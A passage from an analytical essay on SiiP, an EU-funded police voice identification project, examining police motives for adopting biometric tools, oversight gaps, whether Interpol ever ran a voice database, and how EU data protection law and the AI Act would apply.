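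### What people expect of a modern police force

Several practitioners said that a competent force has to use the tools that exist. A Dutch innovation manager told Jansen that police who could have prevented a serious crime with face recognition "will be blamed for not applying it". A programme manager, apparently from the Dutch police and not from SiiP, would find it "very weird if the police were not looking at it". That is a fair argument for researching a tool, since police can't judge one they have never examined, but it doesn't oblige them to use the tool, because a good trial may show that it doesn't work.

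Jansen explains this attitude with the term "organisational optimisation logic". Police see crime partly as their own failure to prevent it, so each serious crime seems to reveal a problem in the organisation, such as too little information or too much manual work. Data systems are supposed to fix such problems. They also help the police look capable and up to date, as people expect, so adopting technology can improve their reputation even if it doesn't help them catch anyone.

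After the 2016 attacks in Brussels, the Belgian federal police tried out face recognition at the airport and issued a press statement during the trial. A policy adviser said the statement was meant to show that the police were making extra efforts to prevent another attack. The adviser also recalled the system matching a young blonde woman with a man in his sixties who had glasses and a moustache. The Dutch police sped up their purchase of Catch after the same attacks, when intelligence suggested that a suspect was hiding among asylum seekers in the Netherlands. The biometrics specialist received a letter from the deputy chief ordering the purchase and thought the system would otherwise have been stuck on the IT agenda.

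The claim is plausible for SiiP, but the evidence is weaker. In the remarks Jansen quotes, the two SiiP interviewees talk about investigative needs, and neither says the project would improve the police's reputation. The partners publicised SiiP heavily, but they also had a product to sell. Jansen did not measure how well any of the systems worked, so we can't tell from the thesis whether reputation mattered more than usefulness. Practitioners may have believed that the tools would help. In Denmark, concern for reputation worked against adoption. The police put off exploring face recognition because the subject was "too much of a hot potato", and their privacy officer wanted to check vendors' promises before buying anything.

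The practitioners felt they would be criticised whatever they did. A Belgian adviser observed that the public objects when police invade privacy but also demands that they catch criminals and prevent attacks. A senior officer, speaking off the record, complained that researchers and campaigners think about the people a system might wrongly accuse and neglect the victims it might help. Jansen's sample gives this complaint some support, since none of the civil society groups named in the thesis is a victims' organisation. Counting only false matches leaves out the harm done when police abandon an investigation for lack of a lead.

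Weighing the two requires knowing how often voice identification solves a case that police could not have solved otherwise. The SiiP partners could have started this count with the real cases from the Lyon field test. False matches also harm victims, because detectives who spend time on the wrong person have less time to find the right one.

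## Safeguards and accountability in police voice identification

People whom police misidentify by voice need a way to find out and object. For that, the public has to know that police use such a system and who decided to adopt it. It also takes rules about whose voices police may store, and a body with the power to remove wrong entries.

The Belgian trial of face recognition at Brussels airport shows how easily oversight can fail. According to Jansen, the body that supervises Belgian police databases learned of the trial from a police press statement. It ordered the police to stop because Belgian law allowed automatic data collection for that kind of database only from number-plate cameras. An official at the body called the trial "amateurism" and said it had all kinds of other problems, but the body relied on one legal ground to avoid further argument. It had the power to stop the trial,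 but might never have used that power if the police hadn't publicised the trial.

The data protection officials Jansen interviewed in Belgium, Britain and the Netherlands wanted police to use such technology within the law. They did not think it was their job to keep it away from the police. Jansen concludes that these officials assume police will use a system and ask under what conditions the police may use it.

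### What outsiders could learn about SiiP

In February 2020, Jansen asked the EU's Research Executive Agency for its files on SiiP. The correspondence is public on AskTheEU.org, a website for such requests, under the title *Information related to the H2020 Speaker Identification Integrated Project (SiiP) project*. Jansen wanted to know, among other things, where the training recordings came from, whether anyone had found bias against particular languages or dialects, and what types of crime the police tests had focused on.

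The agency replied that it held more than 70 documents, totalling at least 3,900 pages, and would need about 100 working days to process them. It said it could process at most 15 documents within the legal time limit, and it gave Jansen three working days to narrow the request. Jansen then asked for the evaluation of the proposal, the annex to the grant agreement, the one ethics report on the agency's list, and the project reports from the period of police testing. The agency found three project reports from that period. It sent a reply and six other files, four of them labelled redacted. One of the six concerned a film summarising the demonstrations.

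Jansen appealed for the full evaluation, arguing that the public had paid for the project and had a right to know why the EU approved it. The website still lists the appeal as awaiting a decision, though the page may be out of date. Some redaction is normal when companies are involved, but a researcher who knew exactly what to ask for had trouble getting basic facts about the tests.

### The safeguards on offer

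According to the closing report on CORDIS, SiiP's partners set up an ethics advisory board at the start, which worked until after the final review, about two months after the project ended. They also produced a table of legal and ethical recommendations and set out to write procedures for the warrants that police would need to enrol a suspect's voice. But the partners give no example of the board stopping or changing anything. One of their stated aims for the research on society was to "show the substantial benefits" of SiiP, which assumes that those benefits exist. A board inside such a project can improve the system, but it is badly placed to conclude that nobody should build it.

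Privacy by design means building limits on personal data into the software, where they are harder to set aside than a promise. SiiP's engineers, for example, simulated phone taps during development and planned to keep suspects' personal details in a separate file from their voiceprints. A Dutch police innovation manager who was developing a face comparison system for Amsterdam's football stadium made the best argument for this approach. In that system's design, the camera turns each face into a set of numbers and discards the picture, and police can link the numbers to a ticket after a violent incident. The manager told Jansen that privacy should not "depend on my good behaviour", because police who have a picture of a terrorist will sooner or later be tempted to search for it. Privacy by design could offer less protection in SiiP's social media search, because the purpose of that search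 was to collect strangers' recordings and compare them with suspects' voices.

SiiP's programme manager also described the list of three to five candidates as a safeguard, because it leaves the decision to an investigator. The Dutch police go further with Catch, their system for searching police photographs. Two experts check the shortlist separately, and the department reports the more cautious of their two conclusions. The published accounts of SiiP describe no such second check. A shortlist also links the wrong people's voices to a crime, since at least four of the names on a list of five are wrong, and all five are if the speaker is not in the database. Those people need to know whether police keep a record of that link.

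Practitioners valued openness mainly as a way to calm criticism. The Dutch police's lead biometrics specialist blamed the controversy over face recognition in South Wales on a force that "never explained properly what they were doing". Jansen points out that this view attributes opposition to a lack of information, when some opponents understand the technology and object to police having it.

Jansen objects more broadly that all these practices help police introduce biometric systems with the "least amount of friction possible". They reduce particular harms without settling whether police should have the power at all. This account of what the practitioners said is convincing, but the safeguards are still worth having. A second expert protects a wrongly matched person whatever the police's motive for hiring one, and opponents need openness to get the facts for their case.

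### Was SiiP only research?

Both SiiP interviewees stressed to Jansen that the project was research. The programme manager said nobody had meant to use the system on real material, such as recordings from crime scenes. Jansen sees the research label as a deliberate way to separate the technology from its consequences.

Other accounts of the project contradict the manager. The partners say in the closing report that police used the Lyon field test to solve real cases. Interpol's notice about the test, *Speaker Identification Integrated Project SIIP Field test 2*, promised "a research database with real audio-recordings". *EU language biometrics projects research for police and intelligence services* (2017) reports that the Metropolitan Police and the Portuguese police supplied voice files for the test, and that the software compared them with tapped calls and material from the internet. Khelif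 and colleagues write that the evaluation used police data "that allowed the resolution of real cases".

That last phrase suggests how the accounts might fit together. Police may have brought recordings from cases they had already solved so that they could check the software against a known answer, and the partners may later have turned this into a claim that SiiP solved cases. If so, the claim of success would be weaker, but the recordings would still be real police data. The manager's statement could be true of the early development work and its simulated calls, but it is hard to reconcile with Lyon.

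The label also affects which law applies. In the closing report, the partners say that the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covered SiiP's development and that the Law Enforcement Directive, its counterpart for police, covers its use. But the project ended in April 2018, before the GDPR took effect on 25 May and before the 6 May deadline for EU countries to put the Directive into national law. The Lyon test therefore fell under older, patchier rules. The EU's earlier law on police data applied only to data that member states exchanged with each other.

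A Belgian police adviser made a fair argument for testing before legislating, calling it a chicken-and-egg problem because police could spend a long time on a legal framework for a tool that turns out to be useless. The adviser wanted a law allowing trials for a limited time and under set conditions, followed by a joint decision on whether to continue. This would improve on the airport trial if someone outside the police could veto further use. In July 2017, Interpol was already describing SiiP as a test platform for technologies that police would use in the future.

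### Does Interpol have a voice database?

In the abstract of their 2021 article, Jansen and colleagues call SiiP's database "now the third largest biometric database at Interpol". Jansen's thesis calls it Interpol's third biometric database and cites the June 2018 article in The Intercept, which says SiiP "will join Interpol's existing fingerprint and face databases". The number three probably comes from adding voices to those two, and "third largest" may have started as "third". Interpol also had a DNA database, which would make voices the fourth. The 2021 article may rest on interviews or documents that its abstract does not identify, but the thesis, submitted a month later, cites no other source for the claim.

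Other evidence from 2018 suggests that Interpol's use of SiiP was still only planned. An article on CORDIS, written before the project ended, says that SiiP "may actually join" Interpol's other biometric databases. In May 2018, IEEE Spectrum reported that Interpol was still evaluating the software (Idiap, 2018, republished the article's opening). In the closing report, the partners said that uptake of the full system was unlikely in the short term and that Interpol would still need a mandate to run the exchange of voice data.

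Interpol's later publications do not mention a voice database. In April 2026, Interpol's *Our databases* listed fingerprints, DNA profiles, a DNA system for identifying missing people through their relatives, and faces. It also included specialised collections, such as those on stolen boats and maritime piracy. Interpol's *Annual Report 2023* counts 19 databases and describes a new Biometric Hub, to which police can upload fingerprints and facial images. Interpol's page about SiiP describes the project in the past tense and presents combining voices with other biometrics as something for the future.

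SiiP had a database for its tests, but there is no good public evidence that Interpol ever put one into regular use. Interpol could have an unlisted system, although it would be odd not to list a database meant for police in some 190 countries. The claim in the abstract needs better evidence before it can be repeated as fact.

The software may still be in use elsewhere. The partners say they installed it at the police forces in the project and trained officers on site at the Metropolitan Police and the Portuguese Polícia Judiciária. They do not say whether either force kept using it. Interpol could also acquire voice identification through another project. Statewatch's *Interpol* (2023) reports that Interpol was building INSIGHT, a data analysis platform funded with more than $12 million from the US State Department, and eventually wanted it to include audio recognition.

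### The planned sharing centre

The database at issue was the SIIP Info Sharing Center, which the partners wanted to locate at Interpol. As Khelif and colleagues describe it, a "donor" police force would upload the voiceprint of an identified suspect, with personal details in a linked file. A "recipient" force would enter one of the suspect's known identities to retrieve the voiceprint and the file. Any force could be both a donor and a recipient, and Interpol staff would monitor the exchange.

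Donors would have to guarantee that their data was authentic and of high quality, but Khelif and colleagues mention no guarantee that police had obtained the recordings lawfully. In The Intercept, Cynthia Wong of Human Rights Watch asked how Interpol could ensure that other agencies' voice samples came from lawful interception when many countries regulate surveillance badly. The SiiP partners did plan a warrant procedure, but this helps only if the courts issuing the warrants are independent.

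Edin Omanovic of Privacy International said nobody knew who would audit the "blacklist", what rules would govern additions to it, or what would happen to someone listed by mistake. Wong also worried about governments that jail journalists and treat dissent as a crime. Interpol's existing alerts show that this concern is realistic. Freedom House, an American organisation that monitors political rights, recorded 11 incidents in 2025 in which governments used Interpol's Red Notices or similar alerts to repress people abroad, according to Red Notice Monitor, a blog about those alerts. A false entry in a voice database could be harder to discover. People may learn of a Red Notice when border police stop them, but a voice search can happen without any contact. Deleting a record centrally also does not by itself remove copies that recipients have already downloaded.

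Omanovic objected to police putting people who post material online into "secret databases", a practice that goes beyond the partners' published design. The software would analyse strangers' voices to compare them with those of known suspects, but would not add the strangers to the blacklist.

### The rules in 2026

Under the Law Enforcement Directive, a voiceprint that police use to identify someone is sensitive data. Police may process it only when strictly necessary and with suitable safeguards. They also need a specific basis in law, unless they are protecting someone's vital interests or the person has "manifestly made public" the data. That last exception arguably doesn't cover voiceprints made from YouTube videos, because the person who posted the video published only their voice, and the police made the voiceprint. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's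 data protection authorities, took the same view of photographs and face recognition in its 2023 guidelines.

People can ask police for access to their data and for corrections. Police may refuse to confirm that they hold anything if an answer would harm an investigation. The person can then ask the data protection authority to check on their behalf.

The Directive governs what EU police send to Interpol, but Interpol follows its own Rules on the Processing of Data. These make the country that supplies data responsible for its accuracy, and Interpol's constitution forbids it to take part in political, military, religious or racial matters. Complaints go to the Commission for the Control of Interpol's Files. Once the commission accepts a request as admissible, it has four months to decide on access and nine months to decide on correction or deletion. JD Supra's *Lyon, France*, a commentary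 on the commission's report for 2024, describes delays in meeting these limits. Interpol's General Assembly changed the commission's statute in November 2025, but Interpol had not published the new text when Red Notice Monitor's *Wrapping up the 2025 INTERPOL General Assembly in Morocco* appeared. The complaints process does not help people who have no reason to suspect that Interpol holds their voice.

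The EU's AI Act of 2024 recognises voice as a feature that can identify people, but its strictest rules fit faces and public places better. Since 2 February 2025, the Act has banned AI systems that build face recognition databases by untargeted scraping of images from the internet or security cameras, but it has no equivalent ban for voices. Its limits on live biometric identification by police apply to physical places open to the public, not to phone calls or social media. It also bans using biometric data to infer characteristics such as race, religion or political opinions, but it does not name accent and makes an exception for categorising biometric data in law enforcement.

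A voice search like SiiP's would probably count as "high-risk" under the Act. Before police act on a match, two competent people must separately confirm it, unless EU or national law considers this disproportionate for police work. The Dutch procedure for Catch is similar. Police must also request approval from a court or similar authority within 48 hours when they search recordings for a particular suspect. They need no approval for a first identification of a possible suspect based on facts directly linked to the crime. This exception could cover the unknown caller on a tapped phone, one of SiiP's main targets. Police must register high-risk systems in a section of the EU register that the public cannot see.

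Under the 2024 text of the EU AI Act, the high-risk rules apply from 2 August 2026, and public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to bring systems they already use into compliance. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for systems like SiiP to 2 December 2027 at the latest, so the original dates may no longer apply. The Act exempts testing before a system's release, but not testing in real-world conditions. Police who repeated the Lyon test with open cases would therefore probably not qualify for the exemption, even if they called the project research.

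Interpol could probably avoid the Act even if it ran the sharing centre. The Act exempts international organisations that use AI for law enforcement cooperation with the EU or its member states, provided they offer adequate safeguards for fundamental rights. Interpol fits the first part well, but whether its safeguards are adequate depends on how European supervisors judge its data rules and complaints body. Police in an EU country would still have to obey EU law when acting on a match from Interpol.

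### From one speaker to a network

SiiP led to another EU-funded project, ROXANNE, which combined voice, language and video analysis to map criminal networks. SiiP's programme manager told Jansen that SiiP was about "finding one unknown speaker" and ROXANNE was about the whole network. Jansen describes ROXANNE's method as N:N comparison, in which software compares recordings with each other to work out who associates with whom. This makes a wrong match more serious, because it can connect a person to everyone else in the network.

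ROXANNE had 25 partners from 15 countries, and 11 law enforcement agencies took part, according to Biometric Update's *EU program creates criminal network investigation platform with Phonexia voice biometrics*. The partners created realistic synthetic communications of an imaginary crime group, which let researchers test the software without real suspects' calls. They also planned to offer the platform to European police under an open-source licence. An open licence makes the software easier to inspect and adopt, but it does not show outsiders how a particular force uses it.

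### Reform or refusal

Jansen uses the term "data legitimacy" to describe how data systems now shape both how police justify their power and how others challenge it. Practitioners' own explanations suggested that police adopt such systems partly to look competent. Politicians and funders encourage them. Critics object for different reasons, and police can choose which objections to answer. Jansen finds that police prefer complaints about privacy and technology, which they can address with a new procedure, to complaints about why they watch some communities more than others. SiiP fits this pattern, since its partners listed privacy as one of the main challenges the project would solve, alongside criminals' false identities.

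The activists Jansen interviewed disagreed about whether to reform such systems or refuse them. A digital rights advocate said that a surveillance system that works badly is bad, but one that works really well is "awful". A community activist opposed improving the accuracy of tools that, in the activist's view, companies train on "Black and Brown bodies". For people who hold this position, better accent recognition would make SiiP worse.

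The case for reform is more practical. Anti-discrimination groups told Jansen that politicians respond more readily to a breach of data protection law than to a charge of racism, and that safeguards can reduce the harm people suffer now. One advocate called this a "catch-22", because helping to write the safeguards also helps to normalise the system. Charities also face legal limits on political campaigning, and some find it easier to ask for a moratorium than a ban.

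A privacy advocate suggested a position between the two, which Jansen sums up as "no, unless". Police would have to prove that a system is necessary before anyone discussed the conditions for using it. SiiP's partners never published figures that could prove SiiP was necessary.

Much of the disagreement depends on whether police will get the technology anyway. If they will, refusing to discuss safeguards leaves the people affected by the technology with less protection. SiiP is some evidence that adoption is not inevitable. The partners had working software and the interest of police from dozens of countries, yet Interpol seems not to have adopted it. But there is no sign that public opposition was the reason. The obstacles the partners mentioned were Interpol's lack of a mandate and whether police forces would be willing to adopt the system.
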